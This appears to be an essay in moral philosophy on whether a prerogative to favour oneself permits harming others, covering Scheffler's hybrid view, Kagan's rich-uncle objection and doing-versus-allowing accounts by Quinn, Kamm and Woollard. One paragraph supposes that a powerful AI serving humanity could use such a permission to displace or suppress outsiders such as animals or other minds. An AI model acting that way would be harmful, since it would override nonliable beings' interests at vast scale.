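# Declining to Help and Doing Harm: How Far a Permission to Favour Oneself Extends

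## The question, and the distinctions it rests on

Most people believe that morality lets a person favour herself to some extent. She may keep her savings even when a stranger would benefit more from them, and she need not die so that two others can live. Moral philosophers call this permission a prerogative, or an option. They disagree about how far it extends, particularly whether someone who may refuse to help others for her own sake may also harm them for her own sake.

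Two cases illustrate the disagreement. In Keep, a woman has a fatal illness and a single dose of the drug that cures it. Two strangers have a milder form, also fatal, which half the dose would cure. She takes all of it and they die. In Seize, the two strangers have the dose and are about to share it. The woman kills them both, takes the drug and recovers. In both cases one person lives and two die, and the woman would have died had she acted otherwise. Yet most people think that she may keep the dose in Keep, although giving it away would be heroic, and that she commits murder in Seize. Ownership does not seem to explain the difference. If the drug were sitting unowned in an abandoned clinic, and the cases differed only in who reached it first, killing the strangers for it would still look like murder.

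The woman's own stake is the same in both cases. If the prospect of dying excuses her from giving the dose away in Keep, she can point to the same prospect in Seize, where a duty not to kill requires her to accept her own death. Does her permission to favour herself count only against the duty to help, or also against the duty not to harm? If it counts against both, which harms does it permit? In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Kagan raised this problem for Samuel Scheffler's formula, which allows an agent to give her own interests some fixed multiple of their impartial weight.

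### Permissions and duties

The impartially best act is the one with the best outcome when everyone's gains and losses count equally, including the agent's own. Consequentialists hold that a person must always choose it. A prerogative is a permission to do less good than that because of what the agent would have to sacrifice. *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an evening at a food bank, which would do more good than an evening in front of the television. A consequentialist must therefore call watching television wrong, but most people would not.

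The permission has limits. In Peter Singer's well-known case, nobody may let a child drown in a pond to keep their own clothes clean. Some philosophers also think that the larger the sacrifice a person would have to make, the more weight she may give it relative to the benefit to others. For illustration, she might be permitted to refuse others a benefit almost five times as large as her own sacrifice if helping would give her a headache, and one almost twenty or thirty times as large if it would take her legs or her life.

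A constraint departs from the benchmark in the opposite direction. It is a duty not to treat someone in a certain way even when doing so would have better results overall. The usual example is a duty not to kill one innocent person to save two. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, gives a stricter test. A moral view contains a restriction on a type of act if it forbids one such act even to stop two or more other people from each committing a comparable one. By that test, someone who may not commit one murder to prevent two murders by others is under a constraint. Constraints need not be absolute. One can hold that killing an innocent person is wrong when it saves two lives but permissible when it saves a hundred.

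Many moral views contain both elements. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023) on his book *The Rules of Rescue*, Theron Pummer combines prerogatives not to spend one's life helping with constraints against helping by means of harm, lies or theft. This combination gives the intuitive verdicts on Keep and Seize, but it does not yet explain why the cost to the woman should matter in one case and not the other.

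An agent-relative permission rests on the agent's own stake, so a third party without that stake does not have it. Suppose a woman can save either herself or two strangers from drowning. She may save herself. A passing sailor with no tie to any of them, who can reach either her or the two, must save the two. The woman's permission to prefer her own life does not extend to the sailor. If there are permissions to harm that only the person in danger holds, they are agent-relative in the same way.

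Some philosophers doubt that prerogatives explain even the ordinary permission not to help. Frowe, in *Help! The Ethics of Rescue*, rejects them in favour of an agent-neutral account, one that does not appeal to the agent's greater concern for herself. On her view, the duty to rescue is limited because our duty to use ourselves as a means to other people's benefit is limited. If Frowe is right, the woman in Keep may decline to help without giving her own interests extra weight, so there is no such weight to carry over to Seize.

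### Justifications for harming

Writers on the ethics of harm commonly start from rights. A person ordinarily has a right not to be killed by others, and anyone who defends a killing has to explain why that right did not rule it out.

One answer is that the person was liable, meaning that she had lost, usually through her own conduct, the right that a nonliable person keeps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a man who sets out to kill another out of jealousy of his success, and whose victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. If the victim throws it, the attacker has no grounds for complaint, is owed no compensation, and may not fight back. Theorists disagree about whether he forfeited a right or never had one that covered those circumstances, but either way the victim does not wrong him.

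A lesser-evil justification, by contrast, overrides a right that the victim still has. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, and most people who think the engineer may turn the trolley believe she overrides that right to save the five. Because he still has the right, the harm she prevents must be much greater, counted impartially, than the harm she causes. This also explains why many people think the victims of such harms are owed compensation.

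As Parry, in *Authority and Harm*, points out, both justifications are agent-neutral, since anyone in a position to act could rely on them. Neither helps the woman in Seize. The strangers have not made themselves liable, and two deaths are not a lesser evil than one. If she may kill them, it would have to be on agent-relative grounds, which Parry lists as a further candidate that some theorists accept. (He himself adds another, the command of a legitimate authority, which has no bearing on her case.)

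Jonathan Quong is among those who accept agent-relative grounds, and he argues in *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* (2016) that a person sometimes has a prerogative to harm people who are not liable to be harmed. Defenders of such prerogatives do not usually extend them to anything like Seize. Quong and Frances Kamm, for instance, deny that a person may save herself from a trolley by throwing an innocent person in front of it. The dispute is therefore mainly about where the permission ends between Keep and Seize.

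Two kinds of people come up constantly in that dispute. A bystander plays no part in creating the danger. If Victor throws a grenade at an attacker and the blast also hits Billy, who is nearby, Billy is a bystander. Writers on trolley cases also use the word in a different sense, for a passer-by who finds himself at the switch. An innocent threat is herself the danger, though through no fault or choice of her own. In Robert Nozick's example, the wind blows someone down a well. She will survive the fall but crush the man at the bottom to death unless he vaporises her with a ray gun.

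Philosophers disagree about whether an innocent threat is liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that the falling woman has no right to kill the man, that she will violate his right if she lands on him, and that she therefore lacks a right that he not kill her. Quong, in an interview with Christian Barry for the Carnegie Council, replied that an unconscious person who falls from a cliff can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can. The justification the man needs depends on which view is correct. On Thomson's view, he can kill the woman without appealing to any prerogative, whereas on Quong's, her right is intact and he has to appeal to his own stake.

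### How a loss comes about

Doing harm means bringing it about, and allowing harm means failing to prevent it. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who stands on the bank and does not throw a life preserver allows it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh separate the distinction between doing and allowing harm from several others that people confuse with it. One is whether the harm is intended. A driver who runs someone over without noticing kills her without meaning to, while a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune allows a death that he wants. Another is whether the harm is certain. A poisoner whose poison had a 20 per cent chance of failing has still killed his victim. A third is whether the person moves or keeps still, which also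 doesn't clearly match the distinction between doing and allowing. An actor can spoil a performance by staying at home that night. A donor who rings her attorney to cancel a payment that a starving child depends on arguably only lets the child die, although philosophers dispute how to classify such cases.

Philippa Foot offered a finer division, based on the agent's relation to the sequence of events that ends in harm. In a flood, for example, opening a dam initiates the sequence, and running a pump that keeps the water rising sustains it. Removing a wall that would have held the water back enables the flood, and failing to build such a wall when one could is forbearing to prevent it. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it. Removing the wall is harder to classify if the victims built and own it, because it then looks much more like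 doing something to them. Woollard has amended Foot's account so that it matters whether the missing barrier belonged to the victim.

A separate distinction is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A man who pushes a stranger in front of a trolley to stop it harms him as a means, because the plan works only if the trolley hits the stranger. The engineer who turns the trolley harms the workman as a side effect, because she foresees his death but her plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Both of them do harm, so this distinction differs from the one between doing and allowing harm. It also allows for a case between Keep and Seize, in which poison gas is filling the woman's room and she can save herself only by venting it into the room next door, where she knows two strangers are asleep. If she does, she kills them, but their deaths contribute nothing to her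 escape.

### A ladder of conduct

Most of these examples concern one person who threatens or rescues another. The permission to favour one's own side also bears on conduct that is less abrupt than killing but more intrusive than refusing to help. Suppose some settlers live on an island, with outsiders on its far shore. Outsiders are beings with moral status (their interests matter for their own sake) who are neither the person nor part of the group whose good the agent is pursuing. The settlers could treat the outsiders, or beings who might have lived there, in any of these ways.

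| Conduct | On the island |
|---|---|
| Not creating a being | The settlers could found a new people on the far shore. They decide against it, and that people never exists. |
| Not helping it | The outsiders' harvest fails, and the settlers keep their own grain. |
| Taking resources it could use | The settlers drain an unclaimed spring from which the outsiders would have drunk. |
| Displacing it | The settlers move the outsiders off the shore and build there. |
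| Suppressing it | The settlers leave the outsiders where they are but burn their boats, so that they cannot become rivals. |
| Killing it | The settlers kill the outsiders. |

The rungs are ordered roughly by how directly the agent acts on the being, which is a poor guide to how much the being loses. Draining the only spring on the island could kill everyone on the far shore, while moving them to better land might leave them little worse off. A fair comparison between two rungs must hold the size of the loss fixed, as Keep and Seize do.

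Keeping the grain is a case of allowing harm, and displacing, suppressing and killing are ordinarily cases of doing it. Declining to create a people is stranger than either, because nobody exists to suffer the loss. Draining the spring is hard to classify. Kamm observes that someone an agent lets die loses only life he would have had with the agent's help, but the outsiders would have had their water without the settlers' help. That makes draining it resemble doing harm. But the settlers have not touched anything that belonged to the outsiders, which has some importance under Woollard's amendment to Foot.

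Unless stated otherwise, outsiders are assumed to have full moral status, meaning that their interests count as much as anyone's and they have the same rights against harm. Without this assumption, someone could defend every rung of the ladder by denying that the outsiders matter. That defence would not rely on the permission to favour oneself, so it would not show how far the permission extends.

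The question also arises for an artificial intelligence whose makers want it to serve humanity within moral limits, as in Nick Bostrom's proposal for a system that does what humanity would prefer among the morally permissible acts. People often leave their prerogatives unused, and they usually affect few others when they do use them. Such a system would look for the permissible act that serves humanity best, so it would tend to use a permission whenever doing so benefited humanity. If it were very powerful, it could affect enormous numbers of outsiders at once, whether animals, other artificial minds or beings elsewhere in the universe. If partial agents were permitted only to withhold help, those outsiders would go without it, but a permission that extended to displacing or suppressing the nonliable could let the machine take their homes or their independence while staying within its moral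 limits. The machine would also be acting for humanity's sake rather than its own, which makes its position closer to the passing sailor's than to that of the woman in the water.

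## Kagan's objection that a prerogative to favour oneself permits killing for gain

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) sought a moral view that was less demanding than consequentialism but simpler to justify than ordinary morality. His hybrid view includes a prerogative, so people do not always have to do what is impartially best, but it has no constraints, so they are always permitted to do it. He thought the prerogative was a reasonable way for a morality to allow for the fact that people care about their own projects far more than an impartial ranking of outcomes would warrant. He could find no comparable explanation for constraints, because he did not see how it could be rational to forbid a killing that would prevent two others just as bad.

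### The formula

Scheffler restated the prerogative in a 1992 essay, "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", which he revised for a later edition of the book. On Scheffler's formula, an agent may give her own interests up to M times the weight of anyone else's. She may do the act she prefers, P, unless she has an alternative, A, that meets two conditions:

1. A would have a better outcome than P, counting everyone's interests equally.
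2. The total net loss to others if she does P rather than A is more than M times her own net loss if she does A rather than P.

Suppose that M is 10 and that a doctor can spend her Saturday in one of three ways. Staying at home is worth 10 units to her and nothing to anyone else. Working half the day at a free clinic would leave her with 8 units and give her patients 30, while working the full day would leave her with 4 and give them 50. She does not have to work the full day. It would leave her 6 units worse off than staying at home, so the formula lets her decline if others lose no more than 60 as a result, and her patients would lose 50. But she may not stay at home, because working half the day would leave her only 2 units worse off, and her patients would lose more than ten times that, 30 units, if she stayed at home. She may therefore work either half the day or all of it.

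If M were 1, she would always have to do the impartially best act, as consequentialists believe. If M were infinite, she could impose any loss on others to avoid the smallest loss to herself. Scheffler did not propose a value, and he called the formula's precision artificial. He also left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality never requires them. In *Sur la portée des prérogatives personnelles*, Boran (2005) reports a deeper worry from Stephen Darwall. If people's personal concerns are independent of impartial value, it is unclear from what standpoint anyone could balance the two, and therefore what could make any particular value of M correct.

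### The rich uncle

Both conditions in the formula concern only how much people gain or lose, not whether the agent inflicts a loss or fails to prevent it. Kagan based his objection on this.

Most people believe that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. The formula agrees only if the loss of $10,000, multiplied by M, is at least as great as the loss of a life. If losing one's life is 500 times as bad as losing $10,000, M must be at least 500. Now suppose that a man will inherit $10,000 when his rich uncle dies. The uncle's loss if he is killed is again 500 times the man's loss if he goes without the inheritance, so any M that permits the man to keep his savings also permits him to commit the murder. A smaller M would forbid the murder, but it would also require him to pay for the stranger's rescue. No value of M gives the answer that most people accept in both cases.

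The formula has the same problem with Keep and Seize. One person lives and two die whether the woman keeps the drug or kills the strangers for it, so the formula permits both acts if M is 2 or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Scheffler's view with a factor of ten, which would allow her to kill as many as ten people to save herself. It also notes that consequentialism forbids killing two people to save one. The hybrid view therefore permits murders that consequentialism forbids, although it was meant only to make consequentialism less demanding.

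Choosing a very low M would not help much either. Boran imagines Sophie, a cellist, who poisons a rival's drink the day before an orchestra audition so that he will be ill for a few days. If the two play equally well, concertgoers lose nothing. The rival loses a few days' health and his chance of the job, but Sophie's chance improves by about as much as his declines. So even an M slightly above 1 might permit her to poison him. Boran concludes that although the formula limits the prerogative, the problem is that these limits are not constraints.

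In 1982 Scheffler had hoped to exclude some projects, such as those of a sadist who tortures political prisoners for a living or a mercenary who kills because he loves violence. Kagan replied that the formula places no restriction on the kind of project a person may pursue. The formula also does not apply only to selfish projects. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads the prerogative as covering whatever an agent naturally wants, including another person's good, even when pursuing it makes things worse overall. A man who killed his uncle so that a friend could inherit would then have the same defence as one who wanted the money for himself.

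Scheffler also credits the objection to Kamm's *Supererogation and Obligation* (1985), an article on acts that go beyond duty, and to David Schmidtz's 1990 review of Scheffler's book. Kagan noted that a constraint against harming would solve the problem, but Scheffler had rejected constraints and offered no other reason to limit the prerogative to cases of allowing harm.

### What killing costs the killer

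Scheffler accepts that the formula has what he calls a symmetry condition. If a person may allow a harm of a certain size to avoid a certain sacrifice, then, other things being equal, he may also inflict a harm of that size to avoid the same sacrifice. But Scheffler thinks the sacrifices are usually very different. Preventing deaths from starvation in distant countries would take a good deal of a person's money and restrict what else he could do, whereas he gives up almost nothing by not mailing poisoned food there. Under the formula, he can therefore be allowed to withhold aid without being allowed to send poison.

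The rich uncle case is harder because $10,000 is at stake whether the man kills or refuses to help. Scheffler first notes that the comparison is uneven, since it pairs the murder of an uncle with the death of a stranger from an unnamed cause. In a fairer comparison, the man could pay $10,000 to stop someone else from murdering his uncle, and it is much less obvious that he may refuse. But Scheffler supposes that Kagan could have found a better pair of cases, so he does not rely on this point.

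He relies instead on the difference between a person's financial loss and his overall loss. Most people who killed a relative for money would suffer terror and self-loathing, and would risk prison and the loss of everyone who loved them. If the inheritance is worth 1 unit to the man and these burdens amount to a loss of 20, he is 19 units better off if he leaves his uncle alone. He makes no sacrifice by refraining, so there is no loss for M to magnify. If he keeps his savings while a stranger dies, he might feel some guilt, but probably nothing nearly as severe. People also tend to find it harder to give up money they have than to go without money they have never had.

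Scheffler then raises a difficulty for himself, which is that some people could kill without qualms. For such a person, the inheritance might be a pure gain of $10,000, and the formula would treat his murder of his uncle just as it treats his refusal to save a stranger. Whether the murder was wrong would then depend on whether he had a conscience. Scheffler adds that the problem might spread. Perhaps ordinary people recoil from killing more than from letting die only because they have absorbed the common-sense view that killing is worse in itself. If everyone came to accept the hybrid view, which does not include that claim, their revulsion might fade, and the formula would then permit ordinary people to kill for money too.

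In response, he suggests that the revulsion might not depend on moral beliefs, and that common-sense morality might appeal to people partly because they already feel this revulsion. He also observes that a murderer who feels no remorse can still face prison or financial ruin, and that killing might be bad for the killer even if he doesn't mind having done it.

These points reduce the problem but do not solve it. A murderer whom nobody suspects will not go to prison, and if he is content, the murder is bad for him only on a controversial view of what makes a life go well. The stakes can also be much higher than $10,000. The woman in Seize kills two people to save her own life. If M is 10, the formula permits this as long as her survival, even with guilt and punishment, is worth at least a fifth of a life to her. It also seems strange to explain the wrong by its effects on the killer, since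 killing the uncle is presumably wrong more because of what happens to him than because of what it does to his nephew.

### One killing and a practice of killing

Kagan's example also assumes that killing and letting die are equally bad for everyone else, which Scheffler disputes. He argues that if people routinely pursued projects that involved killing or injuring others, life would be like Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. A society in which most people do not spend large sums on saving strangers is far from ideal, but it resembles the one we already live in, and few sane people would prefer Hobbes's war to it.

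This would distinguish the two cases even for a killer without qualms, because it concerns others' losses rather than his own. But the formula applies to individual acts, and no single murder would turn a society into a war of all against all. If nobody finds out how the uncle died, other people might lose no more from his death than from the stranger's.

Scheffler recognises the gap and considers applying the formula to rules instead. Rule-consequentialists make a similar move when they judge an act by whether it conforms to the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted. But Scheffler could not judge rules by their overall results alone, because the hybrid view also gives extra weight to the agent's interests. He would have to show that a ban on killing for gain does enough good to outweigh the losses to people who would otherwise benefit from killing, even after their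 interests are given extra weight. He finds this plausible but grants that he has not explained how to do the weighing. He expects some philosophers to conclude instead that people need only a rule of thumb, which would not apply to a killing whose own effects were not bad enough. Others might think the original formula already forbids sufficiently bad killings one by one.

If the ban on killing depends on the effects of a general practice, it would be arbitrary not to judge refusals to help the same way. Whether the man could still keep his $10,000 would then depend on what would happen if people in his position generally gave or refused. The permission Scheffler set out to defend would need a new argument at the level of rules.

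### A prerogative that excludes harm

Scheffler's remaining proposal is to change the formula. He calls the original version a pure-cost prerogative because it depends only on the size of the losses. A no-harm prerogative also lets people give their own interests extra weight, but only if they do not harm others to pursue ends that are not impartially best. It lets the man keep his savings but forbids him to kill his uncle. Scheffler thinks the same approach could rule out lying and stealing for gain, in which case "no-harm" is too narrow a name.

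A no-harm prerogative is not a constraint, because it never forbids the impartially best act. It would permit someone to kill one person if that were the only way to save two others. The four views under discussion can be compared by applying each to three choices, assuming the choices have no further effects.

| View | Keep $10,000 and let a stranger die | Kill an uncle for $10,000 | Kill one innocent person to save two others |
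|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Pure-cost prerogative, with M at 500 or more | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| No-harm prerogative | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Prerogative with constraints | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

The no-harm version also has some odd results. Scheffler describes Edward, who has three options. Option A is what Edward most wants to do, and it harms nobody, but it has the worst overall results. Option B has better results, but Edward would have to harm someone and would enjoy it less than A. Option C has the best results but requires an extraordinary sacrifice from him. Under the no-harm version, Edward may choose A or C but not B, even though B has better results than A. Scheffler accepts this because he thinks that if Edward chose B, he would be harming someone to spare himself the sacrifice that C requires.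 He contrasts his proposal with a view that Kagan called neo-moderate, which permits people to inflict any harm that leads to better consequences overall.

The no-harm version also makes no exceptions for how the harm comes about. It forbids the woman in the gas-filled room to vent the gas next door, even though the strangers' deaths would only be a side effect. Philosophers who think she may vent it need a permission between the pure-cost and no-harm versions.

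### Whether the no-harm version is stable

The no-harm version gives most people's answer in the rich uncle case. But Scheffler needed a reason to adopt it, and for some years he thought there couldn't be one. He had defended a version of it in his 1977 doctoral dissertation but then gave it up for the pure-cost version because of the following objection.

The argument for a prerogative is that people care disproportionately about their own projects. That is equally true of a man who wants to keep his savings and a man who wants his uncle's money, so it gives no reason to treat them differently. Anyone who forbids murdering the uncle but lets the first man keep his savings must therefore think that inflicting a harm for one's own benefit is worse than allowing an equal harm for the same benefit. It is hard to see why that would be true unless harming were generally worse than allowing harm.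 But if it is, that seems to be a reason against killing one person to save two, and so a reason for full constraints. Scheffler would then have to accept the constraints he found so puzzling or return to the pure-cost version.

In the 1992 essay, Scheffler argues that this is a false choice. The objection assumes that anything that counts against harming people for one's own benefit must also count against harming them when this has the best results. He gives two possible counterexamples, one of which is the argument about general practices. A person could believe that a practice of killing for gain would be disastrous, and support a ban on it for that reason, without believing that killing is worse in itself or that it is wrong when it has the best results.

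A hybrid view has to permit some acts that are not impartially best and forbid others. Scheffler's other reason for drawing the line at harming is practical. He thinks prohibitions against harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and fit more naturally with how people think about responsibility for what they cause. These advantages don't show that there is anything wrong with a harm that leads to the best outcome, so they don't support constraints.

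The practical advantages Scheffler appeals to seem to support more than he wants. A simple rule against killing innocent people is easier to teach than one with an exception for killings that have the best results, and people might misuse the exception. If it matters how easily a rule can be taught and obeyed, that seems to favour the simple rule, which forbids the same acts as a full constraint. Scheffler could reply that a rule's usefulness in teaching does not show that every act it forbids is wrong, but then it does not show that killing an uncle in secret is wrong either.

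Scheffler thinks the argument from ease of teaching has considerable force, but he does not claim to have proved that the prerogative should take the no-harm form. He needs only the weaker point that there could be reasons for that form, because then someone who accepts a prerogative need not choose between the pure-cost version and full constraints. Why the prerogative should exclude harm remains an open question for anyone who finds both of his reasons unconvincing. He had taken a similar position on egoism in the book, where he argued that morality could include a limited prerogative but did not try to show what was wrong with letting people always favour themselves.

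He also declines to argue that the no-harm version must be right because the pure-cost version permits murder. That argument would appeal to intuition, and Scheffler had not thought the strong intuitive support for constraints was enough to justify them.

### Constraints, or no prerogative

Many critics have taken the rich uncle case as an argument for constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that anyone who departs from consequentialism by adding permissions must depart from it again by adding constraints, which are part of what makes a prerogative acceptable.

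Some philosophers have tried to argue more directly from prerogatives to constraints. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) argues from a person's prerogative not to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome to constraints that forbid others to suppress her exercise of it, even for the general good. Mack (1998), in *Deontic Restrictions Are Not Agent-Relative Restrictions*, mentions a related argument, that an ethical theory is incomplete if it grants strong prerogatives but does nothing to protect their use. Sophie's prerogative to devote herself to the cello, for example, is worth little to her if her rivals are free to poison her.

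Boran gives two arguments of this kind. The first is that people have prerogatives because they have fundamental interests, and that these interests ground rights which everyone else has a duty to respect. The second is that prerogatives without constraints can lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if nobody does. Musicians who are all permitted to poison each other could easily end up in this position.

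A prisoner's dilemma gives everyone a reason to want a rule against poisoning, but it does not obviously support a constraint in Scheffler's sense, which would forbid one poisoning even to prevent two others. A no-harm prerogative would also stop the musicians from poisoning each other for the sake of their careers. The argument from rights could go further, but only with an explanation of why a person may not violate one right to prevent several similar violations, which Scheffler was unable to find. He therefore thinks the rich uncle case makes the lack of an explanation more troubling, because it shows how much people rely on constraints but does not explain them.

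Other critics have drawn the opposite conclusion, that there is no prerogative, because they regard constraints as indefensible and agree that a prerogative without them permits murder. Kagan's 1984 article leaned towards this view. After criticising three attempts to justify the permission to favour oneself, Kagan suggested that the intuition that consequentialism demands too much might be mistaken, rather than consequentialism.

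Scheffler calls this a dangerous argument for a consequentialist to use, because it relies on the hybrid view's conflict with firm moral convictions, and consequentialism conflicts with some of those convictions too. A consequentialist agrees that the nephew may not kill his uncle to enrich himself. But she would have to say that he must kill his uncle if he could use the inheritance to save two lives, had no other way to save them, and the killing had no further bad effects.

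Like Scheffler, Bennett accepts a permission to pursue one's own concerns and sees no good rationale for constraints. But he argues that the two are separate and largely unrelated departures from consequentialism, since the permission concerns what an agent wants, whereas constraints concern things like whether someone is innocent or has been promised something. According to Scheffler, Bennett thought it "crazy" to suppose that anyone who accepts the permission must also accept constraints to be consistent. Kagan's example is compatible with this view, because it shows that a pure-cost prerogative has terrible results on its own, but not that it contradicts itself.

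Scheffler was sympathetic to common-sense morality, and he thought the hybrid view was most useful as a challenge to both it and consequentialism. Consequentialists have to explain why morality should be wholly impartial when there is a plausible case for at least one exception. Defenders of common-sense morality have to justify constraints, which in the uncle's case means explaining why doing harm is worse than allowing it. They also have to explain why the cost to the nephew counts against his duty to save a stranger but not against his duty not to kill his uncle.

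## Why doing harm is held to be worse than allowing it

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. If that is true, it could explain the usual verdicts in the rich uncle case. Defenders of the doctrine have to say how doing harm differs from allowing it and why the difference matters. Warren Quinn tried to do both in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989).

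### Quinn's rescue cases

Quinn starts from two of Foot's cases. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people learn that someone elsewhere will also die without their help. They cannot reach everyone, so they go on to the five, and the one dies. In the other, a trapped man blocks the only road to the five, and the rescuers would have to drive over him. Most people think the rescuers may go on in the first case but not in the second, although in both five people would live and one would die.

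In *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2001), Muir explains how Quinn separates the two cases. Quinn looks for the agent's most direct contribution to the death, the one that most directly explains it. In the first case, driving off to the five explains the death only because it explains why the rescuers failed to save the one, so the failure is the more direct contribution. In the second, the most direct contribution is running the man over. Quinn calls an agent's part in a harm positive if her most direct contribution is an action, and negative if it is a failure to prevent the harm.

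Muir objects that the comparison is uneven. If the rescuers stayed at home, six people would die in the first case but only five in the second, so we may approve of the first rescue just because it saves as many of the six as possible. It would be hard to construct a pair of cases without this difference, because a person whom someone lets die is normally in danger already, while the man in the road is safe unless the rescuers run him over. A defender of the doctrine can reply that the man's being otherwise safe is part of what makes killing him worse.

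Quinn then adds two cases in which nobody has to do anything for the harm to occur. In the first, an automatically controlled train is taking the rescuers to the five. They see a man trapped on the track ahead and could brake, but then they would arrive too late. In the second, an explosion has badly injured five passengers on the train. While the rescuers are treating them, they learn that a man is trapped far ahead, and stopping the train would take so long that the five would die.

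Quinn thinks the rescuers may let the train run on only in the second case, where they are treating the passengers. In the first case, they need the train to reach the five, so they want it to keep moving, and its movement kills the man. Quinn therefore counts the train's action as their own most direct contribution to the death, which makes their agency positive even though they sit still. In the second case, they don't need the train to move. Their plan would work just as well if the brakes came on by accident, so they only fail to prevent the death.

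The same reasoning applies to people who act for their own sake. Suppose a sick passenger needs the train to take her to hospital and leaves the brake alone, although she can see a man on the track. On Quinn's view she does him harm, and she cannot defend herself by pointing out that she never moved.

Quinn's treatment of the trolley case is less convincing. He argues that someone who refuses to turn the trolley because she wants to spare the one workman must want it to continue past the junction, and so intends the movement that kills the five. Her choice would then be between killing five and killing one. Muir replies that this would seem to give her a duty to turn the trolley, not just a permission. Quinn's own test also seems to count against him, because someone who wants only to spare the workman would be just as happy if the trolley's brakes came on.

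### A person's say over his own body

Quinn uses the case of the man trapped in the road to argue that the distinction matters morally. If killing and letting die were equally hard to justify, the rescuers could kill him whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. They would have to spare him if he stood to lose more, but only because of that greater loss, and his refusal would make no difference. Quinn concludes that the man would then have no real say over his body, which "seems rather to belong to the human community". For Quinn, the body is his only if his say over it can prevail against other people's greater needs.

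As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument requires a right that its holder can waive. If harming the man were just as wrong when he asked for it, the rule would protect his body but would not give him authority over it. No rule could give people authority over everything they care about, since Susan may want to marry Paul when he does not want to marry her. So Quinn gives negative rights (rights against interference) priority over positive rights (rights to aid).

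Quinn was arguing against impartial views, but his argument is even stronger against Scheffler's pure-cost prerogative, which permits killings that consequentialism forbids. Under that prerogative, the uncle would have less say over his life than if everyone were a consequentialist.

Frances Howard-Snyder thinks Quinn has shown that people need some protection against being treated as common property, but not that a ban on doing harm is the protection they need. One could also divide rights into those that protect the upper half of the body and those that protect the lower half, and give one set priority whenever the two conflicted. That would be arbitrary, but she doesn't see what in Quinn's account of negative rights makes them a better choice.

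### What the victim would have had anyway

Kamm's explanation starts from two properties that she regards as essential to letting die. The person left to die loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help, and the agent could have saved him only by accepting some interference with herself. These properties matter morally because a person has a stronger claim, relative to a particular agent, to whatever he has independently of that agent's current efforts. The two strangers in Seize would have lived without any effort from the woman who kills them, and the uncle would have lived without any effort from his nephew.

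This also helps to explain why the same loss can excuse a refusal to help but not a killing. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) discusses Kamm's comparison of two drivers who each wreck their car by swerving into a tree, one to avoid hitting a pedestrian and the other to save someone's life. The first driver swerves to stop himself from imposing on an innocent person, whereas a rule requiring the second to swerve would impose on him for someone else's sake. The first driver cannot complain about losing his car for the pedestrian's safety, because he would otherwise be the one intruding.

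Kamm believes that some killings share both properties of letting die and are morally equivalent to it. Suppose a man is alive only because a tube carries his blood through a woman's kidneys, seriously harming her health. The tube jams, and she can free herself only by giving him a lethal injection. This would be killing him, but he would lose only life that her help was giving him, and she could spare him only by letting the interference with her body continue. On Kamm's account, she may therefore give the injection if she may disconnect the tube and let him die, other things being equal. A nurse who gave him the same injection out of spite would have no such defence, because he was not relying on the nurse's body to stay alive.

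Quinn's definitions suggest a different answer. The woman's most direct contribution to the death is an action, and it destroys a body that belongs to the man, so her need to be free of him would have to be strong enough to override his right. If Kamm is correct, some people may kill for their own sake with no more justification than they would need to refuse aid. But this would apply only when the victim already depends on them, as the strangers in Seize and the uncle do not.

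A harder problem for Kamm is that some victims of killing lose nothing that they would otherwise have kept. Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Lippert-Rasmussen (1999), in *Life-Prolonging Killings and their Relevance to Ethics*, argues more generally that killing someone need not shorten his life, although the usual explanations of why killing is worse assume that it does. If a bullet knocks a man out of the path of a train and he dies of the wound a week later, the gunman has killed him, but the man has lived a week longer than he otherwise would have.

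Kamm's second property still distinguishes these killings from letting die, since nobody would have had to interfere with Franz or the gunman to stop them attacking their victims. But the amount of life the victim lost is not enough to explain the difference, because what Franz does to the prisoner's body seems to matter even if the prisoner would have died at the same moment anyway.

### Sequences and barriers

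Woollard develops this idea of intrusion in her article and in her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). In her main examples, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. Most people think he may drive on. In the other, the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and he can get past only by pushing it down the slope, where it will kill Victor. Most people think he may not push it, even though his own life is at stake in both cases.

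Woollard returns to Foot's idea that a harm is the result of a sequence of events. On Woollard's account, a person does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of that sequence, and merely allows it if his behaviour is only a background condition. Positive facts, such as the fact that Bob pushed the boulder or that it rolled down the slope, can be part of a sequence, while negative facts, such as the fact that no car was in the way, are normally background conditions. When Bob declines to park in the boulder's path, the only relevant fact about his behaviour is negative, so he merely allows Victor's death.

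Removing a barrier is more complicated, because the action affects the victim only by taking something away. Suppose a parked car will stop the boulder, but Bob needs the car to get to the hospital. Woollard thinks Bob merely allows Victor to die if he drives away his own car, but does harm if the car is Victor's, because he then removes protection that Victor had provided for himself.

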